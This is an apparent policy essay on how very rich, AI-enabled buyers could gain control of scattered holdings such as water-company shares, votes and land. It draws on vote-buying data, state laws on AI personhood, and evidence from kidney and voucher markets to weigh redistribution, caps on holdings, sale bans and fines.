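Suppose a share in the water company is worth $10,000 to a household today but would be worth only $4,000 under the firm's control. The firm offers $6,000 per share, payable only if at least 501 households accept. If fewer accept, the deal lapses and the households that accepted lose nothing. If at least 501 accept, each household that accepted gets $6,000 and each that refused keeps a share worth $4,000. A household does better by refusing only if its answer decides whether the firm reaches 501, which is unlikely with 1,000 households. So they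 may all sell shares they value at $10,000 for $6,000, and the firm gains because it will treat any remaining owners badly.

Control also costs less when the buyer doesn't need every seller. Under majority rule, a firm that needs any 501 of 1,000 households can ignore the stubborn ones. A railway that needs every plot along a fixed route can't ignore any owner, so its land would be cheaper if the route could go around a difficult one.

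Finally, sellers do better if they know who is buying and can act together. Disney bought in secret, so the landowners didn't realise how much their land was worth to him. In the voting example, everybody knows what is going on, but this doesn't help them because they have no way to enforce an agreement to refuse.

### What votes have sold for

Shareholder votes have a market of sorts. The vote goes to whoever holds the share on a set day, called the record date, so someone can get a vote by borrowing a share for that day. The lender keeps the risk of any change in the share's price. In one British dispute, the property company British Land revealed that 90% of the shares a rebel shareholder was about to vote were borrowed.

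Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, examined loans of shares that a large US custodian bank made between November 1998 and October 1999. Lending rose on record dates from an average of 0.22% of a company's shares to 0.275%, so some borrowers evidently wanted the votes. Yet the average vote was essentially free, since borrowing a share with its vote cost only an extra 0.64 basis points (0.0064%) a year, or about 18 cents for a one-day loan against $1 million of collateral.

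Christoffersen and colleagues think this happens because shareholders who don't know how to vote let their votes pass to better-informed investors who want the same thing. This differs from the pivotal-vote explanation, which also seems to fit. In support of their view, they find more vote trading where investors seem to have unequal information about a company, and more at companies performing badly. If they are right, an investor whose aims threatened the other shareholders might not get the votes so cheaply.

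Later work also suggests that votes are worth more when they matter. *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess) found that large investors call back lent shares in order to vote, especially at companies with poor performance or weak governance. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) reports that share prices fall once a share no longer carries the next vote, most clearly when the vote is controversial. An average vote price of zero is therefore a poor guide to the cost of winning a close contest.

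Prices are easier to see in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with tradable tokens on how to run a piece of software and spend its funds. ArbitrumDAO governs Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, ARB, can lend their votes to LobbyFi, a marketplace that sells them one proposal at a time. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, a buyer in April 2025 paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens, or about 0.15% of the more than $6.5 million the tokens were worth.

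The buyer used the purchased votes to back a candidate for an oversight committee, who lost. Twelve people were competing for three seats, and a delegate wrote in the forum thread *DAO Discussion* that the purchase lifted him into the top five. If there had been five seats, the purchase could have won him one.

Colebrander and Nave show in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that low prices were normal on LobbyFi in early 2025. LobbyFi's team set the prices, generally at 1% of the expected gain when a proposal had an obvious beneficiary. A block of about 19 million votes was on offer for less than 1% of the tokens' value, but few people bought. Sales at the fixed prices came to 5.2 ether for the quarter, compared with the 81 ether they would have reached if the block had sold on every proposal.

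The block was also much too small to control the organisation. Colebrander and Nave report that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be fairly sure of forcing through a hostile proposal, and the two vote-selling platforms together had about 26 million. A low price for the first few votes doesn't mean the rest will be cheap, particularly after other members notice.

A later stress test had a similar outcome. The software company blockful paid 1.4 ether for LobbyFi's votes to support its candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. It announced the purchase at once and promised to resign if it won. Delegates who had kept some votes in reserve then used them to push it out of the winning places. The 1.4 ether had bought only a chance of winning, which depended on other voters staying passive. blockful's *Governance Security* puts the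 price of a guaranteed seat at about 30 million ARB, or $8.5 million.

Contested votes can be expensive but still worth buying. After a hacker stole $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO, its members agreed to compensate the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two victims that had lost about $21 million in total publicly offered token holders roughly $0.10 a token, or over $9 million altogether, to support repayment. In September 2022 Tribe DAO voted to repay everyone. Colebrander and Nave present this as a possible example of vote buying in a good cause, though the buyers stood to recover more than twice what they offered.

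### How AI agents could make small deals worthwhile

Many goods with scattered owners have been safe from a buyout partly because finding, persuading and paying each owner costs too much. Suppose 5 million people each hold something they would sell for $20, such as their personal records, which people often sell for too little. The goods would cost $100 million. If each deal also took $50 of staff time, the buyer would spend another $250 million on staff. An AI agent that could do the same work for 10 cents a deal would cut the $250 million to $500,000.

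Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, expect AI to make it cheaper to process information, check quality, detect fraud, monitor whether people keep their promises, and make binding commitments. They mostly welcome this. Their argument relies on the Coase theorem, by which people who can bargain freely at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. If pollution harms a town more than it benefits a factory, for example, the residents and the factory can strike a deal to reduce it. Goldstein and Salib also count holdouts under fragmented ownership as a cost to society, since they keep resources from people who could use them better.

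The same changes also make buyouts easier, because a buyer needs cheap monitoring and believable promises to make pivotal offers. An AI agent could also explain such an offer to each voter, estimate the lowest price each owner would accept, and run hundreds of shell companies where Disney ran a handful. Some of the technology for secret deals already exists. Colebrander and Nave describe working prototypes of "dark DAOs", which use secure hardware to coordinate and pay voters without revealing who took part.

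AI agents could also help sellers, so easier bargaining could in principle protect the water town as readily as endanger it. The agents might warn a household that forty apparently unrelated buyers have the same owner, or draft a pact under which nobody sells unless a majority agrees to the terms. Such a pact would remove one of the assumptions that made 101 votes so cheap.

In practice the buyer probably has the advantage at first. It is a single party with a lot to gain, so it has good reason to pay for the best agents and move quickly. Each household has only a small stake and may not realise that it needs a pact until hundreds of neighbours have sold. Even perfect bargaining would only produce an outcome that is efficient in terms of wealth, given what each side can pay, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that such an outcome may not be best for people's welfare.

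### AI money compared with politics and farmland

The table compares Anthropic's finances, described in the first section, with some things a rich buyer might want to influence or own. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing, so it couldn't simply redirect that money to politics or land. The figures for elections, lobbying and farmland are round numbers from about 2024, suitable only for comparing sizes.

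These totals suggest that money on the scale of AI investment could exceed current political spending many times over, but that no single company could yet afford all US farmland. They don't show what control would cost, since spending as much as every campaign combined wouldn't guarantee a win, and a buyer could dominate one farming county without owning all the farmland in the country.

| Item | Approximate size | Compared with Anthropic's commitments |
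|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, 2026 | $900.9 billion | – |
| Anthropic's run-rate revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion a year | 9% |
| All spending on US federal elections, 2024 cycle | $16 billion | Just under 2% |
| US federal lobbying | $4 billion to $5 billion a year | About 0.5% |
| All US farmland, including farm buildings | $3.5 trillion | Nearly four times as much |

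## Choosing between sharing the wealth, barring the buyer and barring the sale

When a rich buyer can afford control of something important, a legislature can give everyone else more money to bid with, bar certain buyers, or ban the sale. Each option prevents more trade than the one before.

The usual legal vocabulary for comparing them comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They start with an entitlement, which is any interest the law will back against other people, such as a plot of land or a quiet night. The law can protect it in three ways:

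- Under a property rule, nobody can take the entitlement unless the holder agrees to sell, at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or agency sets, whatever the holder thinks of the price.
- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder can't transfer it even to a willing buyer.

One good can fall under all three. A homeowner may refuse a neighbour's offer for the house, must give it up at an official price if the government needs the land for a road, and can't make a binding sale while drunk.

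The households in the water town have a property rule, which does nothing to protect them against their neighbours' sales.

A liability rule could make things worse. Calabresi and Melamed imagine 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, and a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The park is worth $10 million and would cost $8 million, but owners who hold out for a share of the $2 million difference can block it. Under a liability rule, the state sets the price and takes the land, so the town gets its park. But an AI-rich buyer that persuaded the state to use this power on its behalf could get land from owners who, like Edith Macefield, refuse to sell.

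The same rule can also protect bystanders. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the neighbours are too numerous to organise and pay the landowner not to sell. The state could tax the sale by the amount of harm it would cause. Calabresi and Melamed prefer a ban if the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, or if nobody can measure the harm objectively.

The first of these reasons gets weaker as buyers get richer, because a firm expecting a hundredfold return might pay the tax and go ahead. That could be a good result if the money made up for the damage. The case for a ban therefore rests mainly on harm that is hard to price. Officials can estimate how much dirty air lowers the value of a house, but they would struggle to put a price on people losing any say over their water supply.

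Calabresi and Melamed warn that bans also redistribute wealth, so people who cite the public good may really want to favour somebody. A ban in the water town would benefit households that never meant to sell, at the expense of the household in debt.

### Sharing the wealth

Redistribution leaves every sale legal. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for redistribution in a world where AI does most of the work. They examine how much control each scheme gives people over the capital that earns the money, and set aside how the state would raise it.

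A universal basic income gives everyone cash, but citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens a little more power over companies, since the state owns shares, can vote them, and still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, sometimes with limits on selling them. As the extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine also giving each citizen a switch that can shut down some of the machines, which would work rather like a strike.

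They describe a common worry that a basic income depends on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps supporting people whose labour it no longer needs. They think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large payments to disabled and elderly people. That is a fair point, but pensioners vote in large numbers, so their example doesn't show that payments would continue if votes lost their influence.

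Even if control of capital is very valuable, the state could hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to. People may save too little, the state may be able to manage the capital more cheaply, and concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, which is the water town's problem on a national scale.

Goldstein and Salib think that markets and democratic redistribution should be enough. They argue that if AI displaces most workers, a majority will demand redistribution, rather than a small, poor minority. The payments, they add, will also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so companies will go on making what those people want.

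Goldstein and Salib reject Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states. The original theory of the rentier state concerned governments that live on income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. But a government that taxes privately owned AI would still need the owners to cooperate. Even if one private company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib say, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or expropriate it.

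They also use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why such a promise might last. A rich elite facing unrest can offer to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the unrest ends. Extending the vote makes the offer believable, because taking the vote back would require broad consent or a coup.

Redistribution can improve access to scarce goods without a ban. In Song's model, a buyer with 90% of a district's purchasing power and 10% of its land ends up using half the land. If taxes and transfers cut the buyer's share of purchasing power to 50%, it would use 30% of the land.

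But Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on elections at almost every step. A majority that wants to tax the AI-rich buyer may fail if the buyer has already bought legislators, regulators or votes. Goldstein and Salib recognise one version of this danger. If AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters, which at the extreme would mean "buying elections directly". They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do a human's bidding, or capping the AI share of the vote, and probably writing such rules into the constitution.

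So their own defence of markets depends on there being at least one thing that money can't buy. Redistribution may well be the best remedy for unequal access to land or electricity, but it can't be the only protection for the political process that decides whether to redistribute.

### Barring the buyer

A cap on holdings leaves people free to sell but limits how much any one buyer can own. If no owner in the water town could hold more than ten shares, the firm would need at least 50 other owners acting with it to reach 501. The indebted household could still sell, though probably for less than $20,000, because the richest bidder would soon reach its limit. The cap works only if the town can find out who each buyer is acting for.

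Screening is more flexible. An agency reviews large purchases and blocks the dangerous ones, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does for foreign buyers on national security grounds. A domestic AI company would mostly fall outside that committee's authority. A broader agency could examine any very rich buyer, but its officials would have a lot of discretion, and the buyer would have a strong incentive to lobby them.

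By late 2026, four US states had passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates the Idaho law to July 2022. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

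Other attempts have stalled or barely begun. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR (2026), *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states not*). Ohio's House Bill 469 went to a committee in October 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*), and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected no AI rules from the state in 2026. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September (James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In June, The Regulatory Review also listed bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending.

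The law Tennessee enacted excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. Its sponsors cited chatbots on election ballots and AI systems that companies had named as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The law Utah enacted forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood, which the law defines to include the rights of persons other than individuals, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*.

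None of this does much to stop a company that follows an AI's instructions. The company is already a legal person, and its human owners can have it buy whatever the software recommends. Oklahoma's bill would have expressly preserved the status of existing corporations, according to BillTrack50. If an AI-run investment company bought 501 shares in a Tennessee water company, the investment company would be the registered buyer, and the state's definition of a person would not by itself undo the sale.

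*How to Count AIs* proposes making this arrangement official. The human owner of an A-corp would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and any contract or transfer that carried the certificate would bind the A-corp. The manager could also authorise lesser AIs to do particular jobs. Courts would need new law to recognise these certificates. Without it, a human director could sign everything the AI puts forward, though this would be a cruder version of the arrangement.

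Ohio's bill is meant to close this gap. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company, according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a legal analysis, quotes the bill's definition of AI, which covers any software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions, even through fixed rules. That may be broad enough to include an ordinary credit-scoring program. But the bill wouldn't apply to a human director who obeys an AI, unless a court could distinguish taking advice from taking orders.

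Denying property to AI systems also has a drawback. *How to Count AIs* argues that courts will need to influence the behaviour of AI agents directly, and that they can do so by threatening to take away the agents' assets. An agent that owns nothing can't pay damages. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws expires or provides for scientific review, and suggests making legislators renew them after ten years. A rule that stopped AI-run companies from buying particular things, such as control of a water supply, would avoid both problems, because it wouldn't have to settle what an AI is or whether it can ever own anything.

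State limits could also meet federal resistance. HPPR describes an executive order by President Trump that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of some grants if their AI laws are more than "minimally burdensome". As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill thought it wouldn't conflict with the order because the bill didn't regulate how businesses use AI. For the same reason, the bill would have done little to restrain an AI-rich business.

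### Barring the sale

A restriction on the sale applies whoever the buyer is, so nobody has to work out whether a human, a company or an AI is behind the offer. The mildest kind is a resale limit, which might last for a set number of years or allow sales only within a group. Universal basic capital could include such a limit, or a ban on sales like the one that normally applies to shares in Alaska Native corporations. Trammell and Ho note that a basic income might need a similar rule against borrowing on future payments, since a person who pledges twenty years of payments for cash today has effectively sold them.

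A stricter approach takes money out of the allocation. The state can give everyone an equal ration of a scarce good, or an equal budget of non-transferable points to claim it with. Whether this gets the good to the right people depends on how much people differ in need and in income.

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, worked out a condition for a good in fixed supply. He defined the ideal amount for each person as what they would buy if everyone had the same income. Prices miss this ideal because rich people buy too much and poor people too little. Equal rations miss it because they ignore differences in need. The comparison uses the variance of purchases, which is their average squared distance from the mean:

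*Equal rations do better than prices if the variance of purchases across the whole population is more than twice the variance among people with the same income.*

Suppose four households share 200 units of water. Two are rich and two are poor, and one of each pair has a greater need.

| Household | Ideal amount | Amount bought at the market price | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 60 | 80 | 50 |
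| Rich, low need | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Poor, high need | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Poor, low need | 40 | 20 | 50 |

The market leaves every household 20 units from its ideal amount, while the ration leaves each only 10 away. The variance of purchases is 500 overall and 100 among households with the same income. Since 500 is more than twice 100, rationing works better. If wealth changed each household's purchases by only 5 units instead of 20, the overall variance would be 125, which is less than twice 100, and the market would work better.

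A wider wealth gap therefore strengthens the case for rationing. So does a higher market price, other things being equal, because income then has a greater effect on who can buy. Weitzman warns that the comparison ignores what happens to the money people pay. If the water town sold its spare water to a data centre and shared the proceeds among its residents, they might prefer that to a ration. He also notes that letting people sell ration tickets makes both buyer and seller better off by the usual economic standard, but may leave the good with people who need it less.

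Points have a cost of their own. They prevent a person who cares little about a good from selling some of their claim to someone who cares a lot. In Song's model, the loss from equal points is the total weight people put on the good, multiplied by

*D = the sum over all N people of θ × ln(N × θ),*

where θ (theta) is one person's share of that total weight. If everybody cares equally, D is zero.

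Suppose two people share 100 hours on a public supercomputer, and one values the time three times as much as the other. Their values of θ are 0.75 and 0.25, so the best division is 75 hours and 25 hours. With equal points, each gets 50 hours. D is then 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13, and the loss is as bad as cutting the supply to 88 hours and dividing it in the best way. If the best division were 60 and 40, D would be about 0.02, equivalent to losing 2 hours.

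An authority could reduce the loss by giving more points to people with greater needs, but Song notes that people would then have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Equal points seem to work best for goods that people need in roughly similar amounts, such as a basic supply of water, and less well for computing time or farmland.

Public ownership prevents the most sales. The state keeps the reservoir or the power line and leases out its use for a limited time, so a bad deal eventually ends. But the buyer then has only one owner to persuade, as in SpaceX's Texas land swap. Public ownership protects the people who depend on a place only if the law also makes it hard for officials to sell.

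### When Russians could sell their vouchers at once

Russia's privatisation shows what can happen when a government gives everyone a claim on capital and lets them sell it immediately. From October 1992 the state issued about 148 million vouchers, one for nearly every citizen, including children. People could exchange a voucher for company shares at an auction, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it for cash.

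The timing was terrible for sellers. Consumer prices had risen about 25-fold in 1992, many families needed money for food, and hardly anyone could tell what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Vouchers mostly sold for between $4 and $20. Even at $20 each, all the country's vouchers would have cost only about $3 billion. Many people sold straight away, and others lost their vouchers to investment funds that failed or disappeared.

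The sale of vouchers was only one cause of concentrated ownership. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own firms on special terms, and managers often later bought the workers' shares. Some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995, in which well-connected banks obtained stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those deals.

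A ban on selling vouchers might not have kept ordinary people in control of the other firms either. Czechoslovakia's scheme, which began at about the same time, barred citizens from selling their voucher points. In the first round they still placed about 70% of them with investment funds, whose managers gained much of the control.

Anyone designing universal basic capital would therefore need to restrict the sale of the shares as well as the voucher, and decide who may vote the shares. The scheme should also pay an income from the start, because a hungry family gains very little from shares that it can't sell and that pay no dividends.

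### A sequence for policymakers

The remedies can be considered in the following order, which moves to a stricter one only if the milder ones would fail.

1. Establish whether the sale would give the buyer power over people who didn't sell. If it wouldn't, leave the sale alone, unless it seriously harms the seller. Deal with poverty through redistribution.
2. Ask whether the good is part of the machinery that decides on redistribution, as votes and public offices are. If so, go straight to step 6, because a promise of future transfers can't protect the power needed to enforce it.
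3. For other goods, work out whether more money would solve the problem. It probably will if producers can expand supply quickly, or if people mainly want to use the good and don't need to control it.
4. If the danger comes from one owner holding too much, cap holdings or screen large purchases. Count all the companies under common control as one buyer, including those that follow the same AI system.
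5. If supply is fixed and everyone needs a minimum amount, set that amount aside as a ration or as points. Weitzman's condition can help to decide whether to leave the rest to the market.
6. If even a single sale would do serious harm, or if caps can't prevent a buyout, forbid the sale. Decide whether to forbid gifts too, and how to compensate holders who were relying on the money.

In the water town, a cap of ten shares would probably stop the firm from buying up the shares, and a guaranteed household ration would protect people in a dry summer. The indebted family could still sell to a neighbour. But the firm could try to buy approval for its thirty-year supply contract, so the town would also have to forbid payments for votes and keep the ballot secret.

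## Predicting whether a ban will hold

The water town could pass a ban on vote buying in a single meeting, but the ban would help only if people obeyed it. Some bans nearly end a trade, but under others criminals take it over, as happened when the United States outlawed the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933.

Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist who won a Nobel prize in 2012 for his work on designing markets, has studied both kinds. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should be allowed to. His book *Moral Economics*, published in May 2026, narrows the definition. The objections must be moral or religious, and the objectors must be unable to tell that the transaction happened unless someone tells them, according to a review quoted in Roth's *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal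 of Transplantation* (2026). Same-sex marriage fits because strangers can't see who is married to whom.

A buyout doesn't quite match Roth's cases, because the 499 households that refused to sell will notice when their water bills go up, and they have a practical complaint as well as a moral one. But each sale is much like those cases, since buyer and seller both want the deal and neither has a reason to call the police.

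### Why heroin is easier to buy than a murder

American courts send drug dealers and contract killers to prison for a long time. Yet drug overdoses have killed more than 100,000 Americans in some years, while murder for hire is too rare to appear in the national crime statistics. Roth (2026) attributes at least part of the difference to how other people respond. An acquaintance would be surprised to hear you were looking for heroin but probably wouldn't report you, whereas they might well call the police if you were looking for a hitman. The police would then arrange for you to meet an undercover detective.

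*Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, the book summary from Roth's research institute at Stanford (SIEPR), puts more weight on the people in the deal. Drug users want the drug and don't regard themselves as victims, whereas nobody wants to be murdered. The comparison is imperfect because addicts also buy repeatedly, giving dealers steady business that hitmen lack. Still, both explanations suggest that harsh sentences do little if nobody reports the crime.

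Roth concludes that bans, like markets, need social support to work well. Legalising a trade doesn't automatically end the illegal version. In The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), he recalls that New York's state lottery took a long time to beat the illegal numbers game, partly because the illegal game let players pick their own numbers. The economist Fuhito Kojima, whose commentary appears in Roth's *Moral Economics in Japanese* (2026), concludes more generally that regulations fail as readily as prohibitions unless somebody monitors, updates and enforces them.

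### Kidney sales under different laws

Kidneys are a good test of whether a ban will hold because most healthy people can spare one and many patients will die without a transplant. Iran is the only country where selling a kidney is legal, as Coy notes in *Horsemeat, Prostitution and Kidney Sales*.

The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids anyone to acquire or transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", though patients may cover a donor's expenses. Offenders face a fine of up to $50,000 and up to five years in prison. About 130,000 Americans develop kidney failure each year, but surgeons perform fewer than 30,000 kidney transplants, about 7,000 of them from living donors. In 2018, about 95,000 people were waiting for a kidney, and the average wait was around four and a half years.

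Prosecutors didn't win a conviction for kidney brokering under the Act until 2011, when Levy Izhak Rosenbaum admitted arranging three sales to American patients for at least $120,000 each. The FBI caught him by sending people posing as customers. He had coached sellers to tell hospital staff they were giving a kidney to a friend or relative. The lack of earlier convictions may mean that sales were rare, or that hospitals were easy to fool.

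Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A patients' association matches buyers with sellers, the state gives the seller a modest sum and a year of health insurance, and the patient pays the rest of a fixed price, which was about $4,600 by 2017. Iranian doctors reported that the waiting list had disappeared by 1999, but critics replied that the list left out poor patients who had never reached a dialysis clinic. By 2017, patients using the official system were again waiting about a year, and some wealthy Iranians avoided the wait by paying sellers thousands of dollars extra on a black market.

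Kidney sellers in Iran seem to fare badly. When the urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 of them in the city of Kermanshah, 85% said they would not sell again. He studied one city in the system's early years, so the figure may not describe Iran as a whole. The system may also benefit patients' relatives, since Roth cites two Iranian specialists, Ghods and Savaj, who think the supply of paid strangers has reduced the pressure on relatives to donate.

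Iran generally requires the buyer and seller of a kidney to have the same nationality, which makes it harder for foreigners to buy one. The Philippines had no effective barrier of this kind, and foreigners received about half of the kidneys transplanted there in 2007. They paid tens of thousands of dollars for the operation and hospital stay, and the seller typically got a few thousand of that. In 2008, the government banned foreigners from receiving kidneys from unrelated living Filipinos, and the number of foreign patients fell sharply.

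Illegal sales continued elsewhere. In November 2008, police raided a clinic in Pristina, Kosovo, after a young Turkish man fell ill at the airport on his way home from selling a kidney. Prosecutors said patients had paid up to about €100,000. The case shows that brokers could find another country with weak enforcement, though nobody has shown that these patients would otherwise have gone to Manila.

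In 2008, Israel barred insurers from paying for transplants abroad that involved organ trading. The number of Israelis going abroad for a kidney fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. The law worked because most patients needed the insurer's money, but a billionaire could have paid for the trip anyway.

Roth favours experiments with paying donors, though he doesn't conclude from this record that every country should copy Iran. He wants both sides to say openly what harm their position could do. He thinks opponents of payment should acknowledge that a ban means tens of thousands of deaths a year, and he acknowledges that some paid donors might come to regret donating.

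### What the public will support

In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Elias, Lacetera and Macis asked 2,666 Americans to compare the current ban with a system of paid donation. The researchers randomly varied the amount donors got ($30,000 or $100,000), its form (cash or benefits such as tax credits), and who paid (a public agency or the patient). Each participant then said whether they would support the paid system at each of five levels of extra transplants.

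Even if it produced no extra transplants, 57% of participants supported paying kidney donors. About 70% did so if it would provide a kidney for everyone who needed one. About 21% opposed payment and 46% supported it however many transplants it produced, while 18% switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough. The size of the payment made no difference, but support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid, mainly because participants thought the kidneys would then go to the wrong people. Many Americans seem willing to let donors earn money as long as rich patients can't pay to get a kidney sooner.

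Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026), in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, tested the effect of a rich buyer more directly. They described a kidney sale and other contested deals to 1,073 people in the United States and nine European countries, changing only the incomes of the buyer and seller. When both earned about $101,000 a year, 35% of participants wanted society to prevent the kidney sale. The share rose to 45% when the buyer still earned $101,000 but the seller earned only $33,000. It was 37% when both earned $33,000, so the income gap mattered more than the seller's low income.

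An AI-rich buyer might therefore expect more public opposition than an ordinary one, but a generous offer can reduce it. When the buyer was richer, opposition to the kidney sale was about 10 percentage points lower at a price of $150,000 than at $15,000. The firm in the water town is offering more than anyone has paid for a share, so outsiders may see the seller's household as lucky instead of exploited. None of the kidney scenarios described harm to neighbours, though, and a high price might reduce opposition less if people knew how the sale would affect the other 499 households.

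A ban on a sale is also weak evidence that the public supports the ban. Roth and Wang (2020) surveyed at least 500 people in each of Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States for *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*. They asked about prostitution, paid surrogacy and kidney exchange between rich and poor countries, which is an unpaid swap like the transplant chain that Satz describes. Most respondents in each country wanted surrogacy and the kidney exchange to be legal, although Germany and Spain ban or restrict both. Prostitution had majority support only in Germany.

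People were still 11 to 19 percentage points more likely to support a transaction if their own country allowed it, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. The survey can't show whether the laws influenced public opinion or public opinion influenced the laws. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups win some bans while most of the public pays little attention. Such a ban may last for decades, but its supporters can't count on neighbours to report violations.

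### What to check before banning a sale

Officials first need to be able to see the trade. California voters banned horsemeat from restaurants in 1998, and Roth points out that restaurants are easier to regulate than home cooking. Officials can easily see a kidney transplant but not a payment for it, so a seller can pass as a donor. German law makes this much harder by allowing living donation only within the immediate family, apart from special cases. But it also blocks kidney exchange, which is a drawback of banning gifts to make a ban on sales enforceable. A richer buyer can afford more ways to disguise a purchase, such as shell companies or a gift to the town's school just before a vote.

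Someone also has to be willing to report the sale. Sellers usually keep quiet if they could go to prison too, so a law can instead punish the buyer alone, as Sweden does for prostitution. But representatives of Swedish sex workers say nervous customers now hurry them, which leaves less time to judge whether a man is dangerous. People selling shares in the water town wouldn't face that danger, so punishing only the buyer looks safer there.

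A buyout is harder to hide than a kidney sale because it involves more sellers who could report it. If each of 501 sellers independently had a 1% chance of reporting the firm, the chance that none would is 0.99^501, or about 0.7%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, the firm would escape 61% of the time. A very rich buyer can make reporting less likely by paying well and holding back part of the price until later, so that sellers lose money if they talk.

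Substitutes can help a ban or defeat it. Kidney exchange helps because it saves some patients without breaking the rule on payment. Dialysis is a poor substitute because patients survive on it for only about five years on average, so the pressure to buy kidneys remains. Other substitutes give the buyer what the ban was meant to withhold. In most of the United States it is illegal to pay someone for sex, but a film producer may pay actors to have sex on camera. A workaround that costs three times as much as the original purchase would deter most buyers, but an AI-rich buyer may pay the higher price.

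Buyers can also go abroad. Many countries refuse to pay plasma donors but import plasma products from the United States, where companies do pay them. Spanish and German couples hire surrogates in other countries, although they may struggle to bring the babies home. Some laws still apply to buyers abroad, such as the American ban on paying for sex with children overseas. Land and reservoirs can't leave the country, so they are easier to protect than kidneys or data, but a rich buyer can still own them through a foreign company whose real owners are hard to trace.

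The last condition is public support, which a rich buyer can try to buy with advertising or gifts to the town, such as a new swimming pool. Residents may then come to see the ban as an obstacle to the town's prosperity. Supporters therefore need to explain early whom the ban protects, because the benefits of selling are much easier to see than a loss of control that may take years to matter.

### When a fine becomes part of the price

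A fine deters a buyer who cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain:

*chance of punishment × fine > gain from the purchase*

Suppose the law sets a $1 million fine for secretly buying control of a water company, and investigators catch one offender in five. The expected fine is 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000. A local bottling company that would gain $150,000 from control expects to lose $50,000 overall, so it stays away. An AI firm that would gain $30 million from cheap cooling water expects to come out $29.8 million ahead, so the fine does not deter it.

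To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed $30 million ÷ 0.2 = $150 million. Catching four offenders in five would lower that threshold to $37.5 million, so better detection can allow much smaller fines.

The same fine also hurts a rich buyer less. A $1 million penalty would ruin a family with $1.2 million, but it is 0.01% of a $10 billion fortune. Finland deals with this by setting larger speeding fines for people with higher incomes. Income-based fines wouldn't be enough here, because a fine that hurts may still be smaller than the buyer's gain, and a newly created shell company may have no income.

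Large fines also raise the bribe an offender would pay. An inspector who discovers the bottling company's purchase can save it $1 million by keeping quiet, so it won't offer more than that. If the fine is $150 million, the AI firm can offer $5 million and still save $145 million. That bribe is more than an inspector earning $80,000 a year would make in 60 years.

The best protection is probably to let several people bring a case independently, including the households that didn't sell. The firm could afford to bribe five officials as easily as one, but each offer might expose it. If each official had a 30% chance of reporting the bribe, the firm would have a 17% chance of silencing all five.

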